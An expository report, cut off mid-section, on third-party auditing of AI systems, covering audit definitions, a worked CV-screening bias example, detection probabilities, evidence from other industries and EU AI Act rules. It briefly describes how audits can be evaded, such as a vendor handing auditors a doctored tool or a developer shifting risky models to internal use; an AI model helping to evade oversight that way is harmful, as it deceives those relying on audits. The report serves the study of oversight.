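# Third-party auditing of AI systems: building the capacity, and the evidence that audits work

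## What an AI audit is

A third-party AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by a party independent of both the developer and the user. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with written requirements (the audit criteria) and gives an opinion on whether the system or company meets them. The opinion is for people who cannot check for themselves, such as customers, investors, regulators or job applicants scored by the system. The justified confidence it gives them is usually called assurance. Financial auditors have long examined company accounts in a comparable way, and similar audits exist in aviation, food and consumer products.

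AI auditing began in the 2010s, when academics and journalists tested algorithms already in use for bias. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) cites well-known studies that drew attention to possible discrimination in criminal justice and facial recognition software. New York City then passed a law in 2021 requiring bias audits of hiring software, and in 2022 the European Union required yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms. As general-purpose models became more capable, attention moved to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) set out a detailed scheme for auditing these companies and said that such auditing did not yet exist. This gap is now pressing because six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have told the White House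 that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for such checks in any industry, classifies them by the interest of whoever carries them out. A first-party check is done by the organisation that provides the thing being examined. An AI developer or deployer that checks and vouches for its own system is doing a first-party check, or self-assessment. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser vetting a supplier. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Even a consultant counts as first party when working under the company's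 control, and a regulator that enforces product law for consumers counts as second party because it acts for the users.

Not all writers on AI use "third-party" this way. Cen and Alur use it only for auditors the company has not hired, including regulators, journalists and non-profits, and call an independent firm on contract an "external" auditor. Brundage and colleagues use the term in the ISO/IEC sense, under which a hired firm can still be a third party as long as the client does not control it.

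### What separates an audit from related work

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance with a set of questions that measures its knowledge of virology. An auditor may use the result as evidence, but also needs a requirement to compare it with, and ISO/IEC specify that the requirements must exist before the audit begins. In red-teaming, people attack a system to find ways of making it misbehave. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming programmes, gives its main aim as coverage, meaning a full view of the harms a system could cause. A red team can succeed by finding many weaknesses, but a list of them alone doesn't show whether the system meets a standard.

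Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product or organisation meets specified requirements. It often follows an audit, though an audit can end with a negative finding and no certificate. Accreditation is the same kind of statement about the auditor's own competence. Government inspectors do work similar to auditing, but with legal powers. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) classes inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration as a form of external audit, alongside the work of independent private firms.

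Academic research is the hardest related activity to distinguish from auditing, since many published studies have "audit" in their titles. Researchers and journalists choose their own questions and usually test a system from outside, without the company's cooperation. Lam and colleagues value this work for exposing flaws in deployed systems, but they do not consider it auditing in the conventional sense because the investigators lack adequate access. They see its public role as a deeper difference, since outside investigators press a company to fix its system, while a compliance audit, like a financial one, provides assurance.

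Careful writers keep to these boundaries, but practice is looser. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take three conditions for an audit from aerospace. The auditor must be independent and external, the process must be systematic and follow a standard, and the evidence must come from tests at the same level as the requirement. A requirement on a whole aircraft, for example, needs a test of the whole aircraft. They note that much of what is called AI auditing lacks conditions such as independence. Writers also disagree about what "assurance" means. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" for a check of a system's outcomes after release, and "assurance" for a broader, more constructive review that also covers how people built the system and runs throughout its life. Their usage makes an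 audit one part of assurance, whereas "assurance" more commonly means what an audit produces.

### An audit from claim to follow-up

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores the applicants and produces a ranked list for recruiters. The company claims that the tool does not disadvantage women. An employer hesitates to take this on trust, so the company hires an outside auditor.

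The claim is too vague to audit as it stands, so the auditor needs criteria, which Lam and colleagues describe as verifiable conditions that allow an unambiguous opinion. One criterion might concern the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group:

impact ratio = selection rate for women ÷ selection rate for men

A criterion can set a numerical floor, such as 0.8, but numbers alone don't cover everything that matters. Lam and colleagues, who work at the audit firm BABL AI, drew up criteria for New York's law that also require the vendor to have completed a risk assessment of the tool and to have a party accountable for bias risks, with defined duties and evidence that it has carried them out.

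The auditor and the vendor next agree which version of the tool, which kinds of job and which groups of applicants the audit covers, and the report will have to state what the audit leaves out. The auditor's access might be limited to sending the tool invented CVs and observing the scores, or it might extend to historical records, internal documents and code. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, in which the vendor runs them and the auditor examines the result. Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, but indirect verification is cheaper at scale and spares auditors from judging the rigour of their own tests.

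In this case the vendor submits the evidence. The tool marked 500 of 1,000 male applicants and 450 of 1,000 female applicants as suitable. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90, which is above the floor. The auditor checks that the figures are true, perhaps by watching the vendor's staff repeat the calculation and by comparing the data with system logs.

An auditor who stopped there would pass the tool. But according to the vendor's risk assessment, recruiters seldom look beyond the first page of the ranked list, and 100 of the men and 60 of the women in the logs appeared on a first page. Measured that way, the rates are 10% and 6%, and the ratio falls to 0.60. Both calculations are correct. An audit adds a judgement about which one describes what happens to applicants. Lam and colleagues use a similar page-layout problem to show why the person who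 checks the statistics needs to talk to the person who reads the risk assessment.

The auditor concludes that what counts is being on the first page, and gives the opinion that the tool does not meet the criterion. The report sets out the result for each criterion, the overall outcome, the scope and the work behind the conclusion. The vendor may correct factual errors before publication but has no say over the finding. Follow-up might be a change to the ranking and a second examination. Even a favourable opinion will go out of date, because the vendor will update the tool. ISO/IEC use the term "surveillance" for the repeated checks that keep a statement of conformity valid, and they allow the statement to be suspended or withdrawn. For frontier systems, Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

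### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors could examine the same tool and both find nothing wrong, yet provide different levels of assurance. Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that in a reasonable assurance engagement the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor then gives a positive opinion that the company's statement is reasonably stated. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does fewer or different tests, or uses smaller samples, and concludes only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate that the statement is materially wrong. For the CV tool, limited assurance might rest on interviews and a brief look at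 the vendor's spreadsheet, while reasonable assurance might require recalculating the ratios from the underlying records.

Neither level is a guarantee. As ICAEW's *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024) explains, auditors can never test everything. Their opinion also concerns the accuracy of a report, not the merit of the company. A firm could truthfully report that it does not collect some of the data it should, and still receive a clean opinion. An AI company with inadequate practices could also receive one if the criteria only require it to describe those practices correctly.

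Limited assurance varies a lot in strength, and the guidance suggests that it may be weaker on new subjects. A half-year review of company accounts can rely largely on questions to managers and comparisons with earlier figures, because the auditor already knows the business and double-entry bookkeeping provides cross-checks. A carbon footprint one employee worked out on a spreadsheet has neither advantage. Evidence about AI safety is probably closer to the carbon footprint, because the controls are new and there is little history to compare against, so a reader of a limited assurance report on an AI company would need to look closely at what the auditor did.

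### Model, product or company

The fault in the CV tool came from the combination of a ranked list and recruiters' habits. If the vendor had built the tool on another company's language model, an auditor could have tested that model with thousands of pairs of CVs, identical except for the applicant's sex, and found no difference worth reporting. An audit of the model covers only the trained system. An audit of the product also covers everything around the model, including instructions, filters, ranking rules, the screen and the people using the product. An audit of the company also examines who approves changes, what other systems the company runs, how it protects them and whether staff can raise concerns.

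Most checking happens at the first of these levels. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and co-authors in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. They also searched 4,259 documents on AI auditing and found 58 that dealt with how the parts of a system work together. About two-thirds of those proposed or conceptualised an approach without applying an existing one. As a warning, they point to aviation, where integration failures contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

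Brundage and colleagues extend the argument to the whole company. They define an abstraction error as drawing a conclusion about the whole from an examination of a part, and they describe several ways auditors of a frontier developer could make one. The auditor might examine the flagship product while the company uses a riskier model internally for research. Engineers might loosen a filter after the audit, so the system in use is no longer the one the auditor examined. Components that are safe separately might be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. Or the public service might have excellent security while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, sit on a poorly protected server. A thief could then steal the weights and run the model without any safeguards.

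This is persuasive for frontier developers, since no test of a public product could reveal the risks of internal use and theft, but less so for a CV tool. Cen and Alur, writing about AI systems generally, argue that auditors often don't need access to the whole development process but should at least be able to query the trained model, partly because a standard test of inputs and outputs works across many systems and is cheap enough to repeat. Auditors should claim no more than their evidence supports, so a clean result on a model justifies a statement only about that model.

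### Error and deception

Suppose the figure of 450 suitable women is wrong. This may be an error, such as an analyst counting some applicants twice. The vendor may also have deceived the auditor by removing unfavourable records before handing over the file, or by supplying a specially adjusted version of the tool for the audit. The false figure looks the same in both cases, but detecting it takes different work. Repeating the calculation and tracing a sample of records will often expose the analyst's mistake. If the vendor has doctored the file, repeating the calculation gives the same false answer, so the auditor needs a source the vendor does not control, such as the employers' own hiring records. The auditor also needs a way to confirm that the tool under audit is the one customers use.

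Omissions are even harder to detect, because an auditor can test every document the company provides and still not know about a system that nobody mentioned. The auditor would have to confirm that the company has disclosed all the relevant models, training runs and decisions, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap", in which the public takes a clean audit to mean that there is no fraud, while the auditor has promised something more modest. The same gap could easily appear in AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading audits of frontier developers, and the two meant to deal with deliberate deception are not yet feasible.

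## What it means for an audit to work

An auditor can go through every step from claim to follow-up and still miss the fault that matters. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), an accounting paper, is the usual starting point for judging how likely that is. It defines audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. An auditor who discovers nine breaches in ten but reports only a third of them scores 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. An auditor who discovers only three in ten but reports them all gets the same score. Better tools would help the second auditor, but the first needs a reason to report what they find.

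DeAngelo's full definition refers to the market's assessment of this probability, which makes quality partly a matter of reputation. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain that shareholders and lenders cannot watch an auditor at work, so they rely on the firm's name. DeAngelo expected large audit firms to do better because a firm that covered up for one client would risk losing many others. Simunic and Stein found the link between having a lot to lose and discovering breaches very vague, and their objection seems right. Fear for its reputation gives a firm a reason to report a fault, and perhaps to look harder, but not the skill to recognise one. AI auditors have had little time to build reputations, so anyone relying on them needs evidence about the probability itself.

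### From fault to report

In an AI audit, "discovers" covers several things that can go wrong separately. The fault has to lie within the scope of the audit, the auditor's access has to be able to reveal it, and the auditor has to recognise it and then report it. The chance of success is the product of four probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(success) = P(in scope) × P(access reveals it | in scope) × P(auditor recognises it | access reveals it) × P(auditor reports it | auditor recognises it)

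The CV tool placed few women on the first page of its ranked list, which was a fault. An audit limited to the tool's "suitable" marks would not have covered the list. An auditor who could only submit invented CVs one at a time would never have seen a list. An auditor who saw the problem but knew nothing of recruiters' habits might have thought it harmless. Another might have left it out of the report for fear of losing the vendor's business.

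Because the four probabilities are multiplied, an audit succeeds only 41% of the time even if each one is 80%. The product also shows which improvements would help most. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for scope, 80% for access, 80% for recognition and 95% for reporting, which gives about 30%. If the other figures held, perfect reporting would raise the total only to 32%, but bringing every fault into scope would double it to 61%.

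They might not hold, because all four have to describe the same faults. A company with something to hide will press for a narrow scope and limited access, so averages taken from cooperative companies would overstate how well an audit of that company would work. More of one kind of access doesn't always help. Cen and Alur point out that no number of queries to a system can show whether its developers followed good practice.

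People also vary in their skill at finding failures. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people probed generative AI for failures with and without an AI assistant. The average share of probes that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the assistant, but 35 of the 71 people produced no failures with or without it.

Auditors seldom examine everything in scope, so they also need a large enough sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether an organisation's staff still understand the research that AI does for them. If a quarter of the work would fail such a check, 17 audits give a 99% chance of meeting at least one failure, since 1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to 58%. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognised only one in five, a true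 failure rate of 25% would appear to be 5%, and 17 audits would again have a 58% chance of detecting at least one failure.

### What a clean opinion is worth

Multiplying the four probabilities gives the detection rate, the share of real faults that an audit finds and reports. A customer reading a clean opinion wants to know how likely the system is to have a serious fault anyway. That depends on the detection rate, but also on how common faults are and how often auditors wrongly flag sound systems.

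Take 1,000 systems, of which 100 have a serious fault, and auditors who wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones.

| | Auditors catch 60% of faults | Auditors catch 20% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty systems flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Faulty systems given a clean opinion | 40 | 80 |
| Sound systems wrongly flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Sound systems given a clean opinion | 855 | 855 |
| Share of clean opinions that are wrong | 40 ÷ 895 ≈ 4.5% | 80 ÷ 935 ≈ 8.6% |
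| Share of flagged systems that are faulty | 60 ÷ 105 ≈ 57% | 20 ÷ 65 ≈ 31% |

An auditor gives false assurance when it passes a faulty system. Before any audit, a customer who picked a system at random had a 10% chance of getting a faulty one. Picking from systems that one of the better auditors has passed cuts that risk by more than half, but a pass from one of the weaker auditors barely changes it. If customers drop their own checks because a system passed, a weak audit could leave them worse off than no audit.

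With p for the share of systems that are faulty, d for the detection rate and f for the rate of false alarms, the general formula is:

P(faulty | clean opinion) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Simunic and Stein applied the same reasoning to company accounts. They set f to zero, assuming that an auditor who sees signs of a serious error keeps testing until any false alarm is ruled out. They separated the credibility of the accounts from the credibility of the auditor, which they equated with the power of the auditor's tests. The two can differ widely. If only 1% of systems were faulty, auditors who caught just 20% of faults would still be right in more than 99% of their clean opinions. The better auditors in the table are right in only 95.5% of theirs, because they work where faults are common. A long run of clean opinions that held up may therefore reflect the rarity of faults among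 the clients more than the power of the auditor's tests.

Financial auditors are supposed to adjust for this. *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, defines detection risk as the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss a misstatement that could be material. The higher the risk of misstatement, the lower the detection risk has to be. In the example, if 20% of systems were faulty instead of 10%, auditors would have to catch about 82% of faults to keep the share of clean opinions that are wrong at 4.5%.

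Auditors can also reduce false alarms by accepting more missed faults, or the reverse. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the system complies with the law, and abandons it only if the evidence passes a threshold. With a stricter threshold, auditors wrongly flag fewer sound companies but miss more faulty ones.

*CleanScore* (2026) shows how much detection an audit can lose in keeping false alarms rare. It describes an audit that tests whether a language model has an advantage on the published form of a benchmark's questions. In simulated audits of 200 questions with a planted ten-point advantage, the main statistical test found the advantage 96% of the time on one benchmark and 100% on another. The full rule, which also required the result to survive a check on the test's assumptions, found it only 5% and 11% of the time. The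 full rule's false alarm rate was at most 0.4%. If one system in ten were at fault and the audit detected 5% of those, a clean result would lower a reader's estimate of the risk only from 10% to about 9.6%.

### Detection, deterrence and correction

People want audits to find faults, to get those faults fixed (correction), and to make companies behave better because they expect to be audited (deterrence). Any of these effects can occur without the others.

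Deterrence can begin before an auditor has examined anything. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes a Danish tax experiment in which letters threatening an audit raised the income people reported. The effect grew with the probability of an audit stated in the letter.

In a field experiment on 608 village road projects in Indonesia, described in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), audits deterred corruption but were weak at detecting it. Before construction began, Olken told randomly chosen villages that government auditors were certain to come, instead of the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from the roads to estimate what each had really cost. The announcement cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly procedural lapses,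 such as incomplete receipts, which could not prove theft. That may help explain why almost 20% of spending was still missing.

The audits in the Indonesian villages also seem to have deterred only the kinds of corruption they covered. The auditors checked the accounts and inspected the roads but did not check who got the jobs. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road in audited villages, against an average of 30% for all households surveyed. Olken cautiously interprets this as a switch to another form of corruption. An AI company that expects auditors to test its public models might similarly move risky work to internal ones.

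Government inspections of factories in India are an example of the reverse case, detection with little deterrence or correction. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2014), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with a state regulator to inspect a random set of plants more often. Inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit these plants and to cite them for violations, yet average emissions did not fall significantly. The regulator largely reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and the extra visits did not find more of them. An AI auditor's findings could have as little effect if nobody with power over the company acts on them.

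An audit can lead a company to correct a mistake that the auditor never detects. If the CV vendor's staff recalculate the selection rates for the auditor, notice that an analyst counted some applicants twice and fix the figure, the auditor will find nothing wrong. This isn't deterrence either, because the mistake was innocent. The number of faults in an audit report is therefore a poor measure of what the audit achieved. A low count might mean that the company fixed its mistakes while preparing, that the threat of an audit deterred misconduct, or that the auditor missed the faults.

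### Ways of measuring effectiveness

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many faults there were, and outside an experiment that number is usually unknown. In a planted-fault test, the organisers know the number because they put the faults there, as researchers have done with language models. These tests are the most direct measure of whether auditors recognise faults, but they show less about whether auditors would report a paying client. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

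An audit's overall accuracy also needs careful interpretation because it combines missed faults with false alarms. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) cites a study in which Zarzecki and co-authors tested methods for detecting whether a model was trained on benchmark questions. Across 25 models, 201 of 335 outcomes (60%) were correct. In the example of 1,000 systems, an auditor who passed every one would be right 90% of the time but catch no faults. The 2026 paper also distinguishes audits that compare the wrong things from audits that are too small. A larger sample helps only when the audit is too small; if the comparison is invalid, it would increase confidence in the wrong result.

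Back-checks test honesty better because they examine real audits. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had an independent agency make unannounced visits to plants in Gujarat, India. The agency measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditor, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. A back-check cannot reveal a pollutant that neither party measured. For AI, it would also require the company to preserve the version of the model that the auditor examined, because a later change could make an honest report look dishonest.

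A second auditor who reruns the first auditor's software may only reproduce its errors. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audit of safety benchmarks and showed five ways that implementation details, invisible in the reported numbers, could by themselves produce a conclusion. When they applied stricter checks, none of their results counted as confirmed. The study covers only two models and five benchmarks, but it is a good reason for a second auditor to build the test from scratch.

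Another option is to give two auditors the same system and compare their conclusions. Disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence, since the 35 people who produced no failures in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* would have agreed perfectly. Overlap between lists of faults is more informative. If one auditor finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, a method that ecologists use to count animals estimates the total as 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The auditors have found 25 between them, so about five remain. But the method assumes that the auditors work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If some faults are hard for everyone to find, the estimate will be too low.

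Inspectors can also read the audit files, as regulators do with financial audits, to check whether the auditor planned the work, gathered enough evidence and followed the standard. But an audit can be well documented and still miss the fault, or careless and right by luck. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) cites survey evidence that audit professionals judge an audit by its compliance with standards, which is closer to what file inspection checks, while individual investors look for competence. Outsiders can't easily compare the two measures, because US inspectors' public reports don't name the clients whose audits were deficient.

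Later incidents have the advantage of being real faults with real consequences. Rajgopal and colleagues compared 14 common indicators of audit quality with allegations against auditors in 141 enforcement cases and 153 lawsuits. They judged the best indicator to be restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, because restatements consistently predicted all six of the most frequent allegations. But the sample excludes bad audits that nobody noticed, and regulators and lawyers choose which cases to pursue. The lawsuits also ended in settlements, so no court tested the claims.

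Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a rare chance to estimate that missing part. The calculation itself is simple:

share of firms committing fraud = share committing fraud and caught ÷ probability that a fraud is caught

If 3% of firms are caught committing fraud, and one fraud in three is detected, about 9% are committing it. But it is hard to know what share of frauds is detected. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001, new auditors, journalists and investors scrutinised its former clients unusually closely. Dyck and colleagues argue that fraud had been equally common at other companies, so the lower rate of detected fraud at those companies shows how much normally stays hidden. They estimate that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%, and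 that about 10% of large US listed companies commit fraud in an average year. Even a third may be too high, since the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds.

The figure covers discovery by anyone, not only by auditors, and the frauds are alleged. The method also needed many companies, and Andersen had audited about a fifth of the large listed ones. There are so few frontier developers that a similar scandal among their auditors would leave almost no companies to compare.

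## Self-assessment and third-party audit

Self-assessment tends to be weaker at reporting faults, and outside audit at finding them. A developer's own staff know which models exist, can look at the training data and code, and can test a model repeatedly while it is still in training. But they work for the company that bad news would harm, which gives them a reason not to report what they find. An outside auditor has less reason to keep quiet, but usually sees less of the system, knows it less well and arrives later.

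Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's own team has a 90% chance of having a fault within its scope, a 95% chance of having the access needed to find it, an 80% chance of recognizing it and a 30% chance of telling anyone outside the company. Multiplied together, these give about a 21% chance that the fault reaches the people relying on the check. For an outside auditor with 60% for scope, 60% for access, 70% for recognition and 90% for reporting, the chance is about 23%, so the two checks are about equally useful to a customer. The auditor would reach 54% with the internal team's scope and access. The internal team would reach 62% if it reported faults as readily as the auditor, so a lot depends on how honestly companies report on themselves.

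Self-assessment also has an advantage that the customer doesn't see. A team that finds and fixes a fault without telling anyone has still made the system safer, probably sooner than an outsider could have.

Outside auditors are useful even when developers are honest, because people who designed a test are poorly placed to notice that it measures the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders who repeat a developer's evaluations often find subtle but important problems. These include errors in the original code, unnoticed bias in scoring methods, and results that change when a prompt is slightly reworded.

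### What EU law lets providers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, although the EU has postponed the dates from which this applies. The assessment is done by either the provider (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) or a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to do these assessments). According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which of them does it depends mainly on why the system counts as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or education. Others are part of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that is already covered by EU safety law.

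| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, with the relevant standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Products under existing safety law | Whoever that law requires, which is sometimes the manufacturer |

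The CV tool falls in the third row. New York City requires an independent bias audit of such software, but in the EU the vendor would use a procedure called internal control. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the vendor to check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the tool complies according to its technical documentation, and that its development process and post-release monitoring plans match that documentation. Regulators can investigate later, but no outsider has to approve the tool before it goes on sale.

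Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body, argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that this is too little for systems whose behaviour changes in use. They point out that internal control requires only one assessment of the quality management system, whereas a notified body keeps the provider under surveillance and can run further tests. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment under either route. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. The CV vendor could therefore pass its own assessment once and, unless a regulator asks, never have to show an outsider whether those changes turned out as planned.

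Until harmonised standards or common specifications exist, biometric providers have to use a notified body and cannot choose self-assessment. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission can issue common specifications as a substitute. For police, immigration and asylum systems, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

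The Commission can also extend the notified-body route to the other listed uses, including hiring. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies, which are in short supply, have the capacity for the extra work. Self-assessment is therefore allowed for the CV tool partly for practical reasons, and evidence that it fails to prevent harm would be a legal reason to change the requirement.

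An AI system that is a safety component of a product counts as high-risk only if the product itself requires third-party assessment, but not every product containing such a system must go to a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. Under Recital 20 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, manufacturers keep that choice when the product contains high-risk AI. Under the amended Article 43, they can use it only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues count toys and some types of machinery and watercraft among the products with this option.

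When the amendment was still a proposal, Jacobs and colleagues warned that it would require assessors to examine the manufacturer's quality management but would in some cases let them skip the AI system itself. The final text requires assessors to examine both. It did not close another gap that Jacobs and colleagues identified, in the rules for medical devices made for a single patient. Most of these devices need no third-party assessment even when the risk is high, so their AI components don't count as high-risk under the Act, and its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to them.

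### When a frontier developer needs external evaluators

For the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the EU instead makes external evaluation the default. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, and its drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories agree that independent external evaluators, as well as their own teams, will test each such model. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, and free from its control in reaching their conclusions.

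A developer can do without them in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that the developer knows well and has no reasonable grounds to consider unacceptably risky. The new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make it materially riskier. A smaller and cheaper version of an existing model might qualify.

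The reference model may never have had an external evaluation itself, because any model already on the market when the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference if it meets the other conditions. This matters little for new frontier models, which soon outscore the ones from 2025, but more for the many weaker models that follow.

The other exception applies when the developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The developer must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, it may proceed with only its own evaluations, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If there are too few qualified evaluators, a developer can therefore comply with the Code without a third-party evaluation.

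In both cases the developer decides whether it qualifies. The reporting rules in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of that part of the Code, still require the developer to justify the absence of external evaluators in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The AI Office can then challenge the reasoning, although the model may already be on the market by that time.

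Even when the rule applies in full, it requires something narrower than an audit. External evaluators test the model, but the developer decides whether the results are acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. The Code requires outside assurance about the developer's risk management only "as appropriate", and outside validation of its security only if internal expertise is inadequate. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, and that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice.

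### How well companies police themselves

Some of the most useful evidence on whether companies deserve this much trust concerns pollution. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. The industry needed to restore its reputation after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, assess their own progress every year and send the association the results, signed by the chief executive. But each company set its own targets, no third party had to verify the results, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

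King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. For each facility, they added up the releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighting each chemical by its toxicity, and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of that size and industry. Of the firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were members in 1996. Because members tended to be large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

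Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, so a customer who took membership as a sign of a cleaner company would, on average, have been misled. The study found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that such a programme can act as a smoke screen, making good and bad performers look alike and giving the bad ones some protection from public pressure.

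The study is limited because firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their progress, although one version of the analysis controlled for lasting differences between firms. The emissions figures also came from the facilities' own reports to the government, and the codes cover more than emissions. Still, the industry did not treat its original design as sufficient. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the findings by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

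Each frontier AI developer sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk in its safety framework, as companies do under Responsible Care. King and Lenox also describe a stronger form of self-regulation. The US nuclear industry's own safety institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

Self-reporting to a regulator has a better record than Responsible Care. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had treated disclosure as a sign of effective self-policing and moved enforcement effort elsewhere, and the results suggest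 that this was justified.

An earlier working paper by Toffel and Short found that abnormal events releasing toxic pollution fell on average at facilities that had committed to self-policing. But the evidence for a decline was strong only among facilities with clean records, and there was no evidence of one among those with a more problematic history. The violations that companies disclose also tend to be minor. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* cites a study by Pfaff and Sanchirico of every case filed under the EPA policy from 1994 to 1999, which found that more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. Companies might have had few serious violations, or they might have chosen not to disclose them.

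Together, the studies suggest that self-policing works best for companies that already behave well and answer to a regulator that can punish them. The EPA could check a facility's record before deciding how far to trust it. Frontier AI developers have no comparable history of inspections, so an AI regulator would find it much harder to tell which ones need less scrutiny.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, before its two fatal crashes, is a harder case because it mixed the two kinds of check. US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own engineers. They stay on the company's payroll but act for the regulator when they approve part of a design. The arrangement gives the FAA expertise it would struggle to hire, and airline safety had long been improving while it was in use before the MAX.

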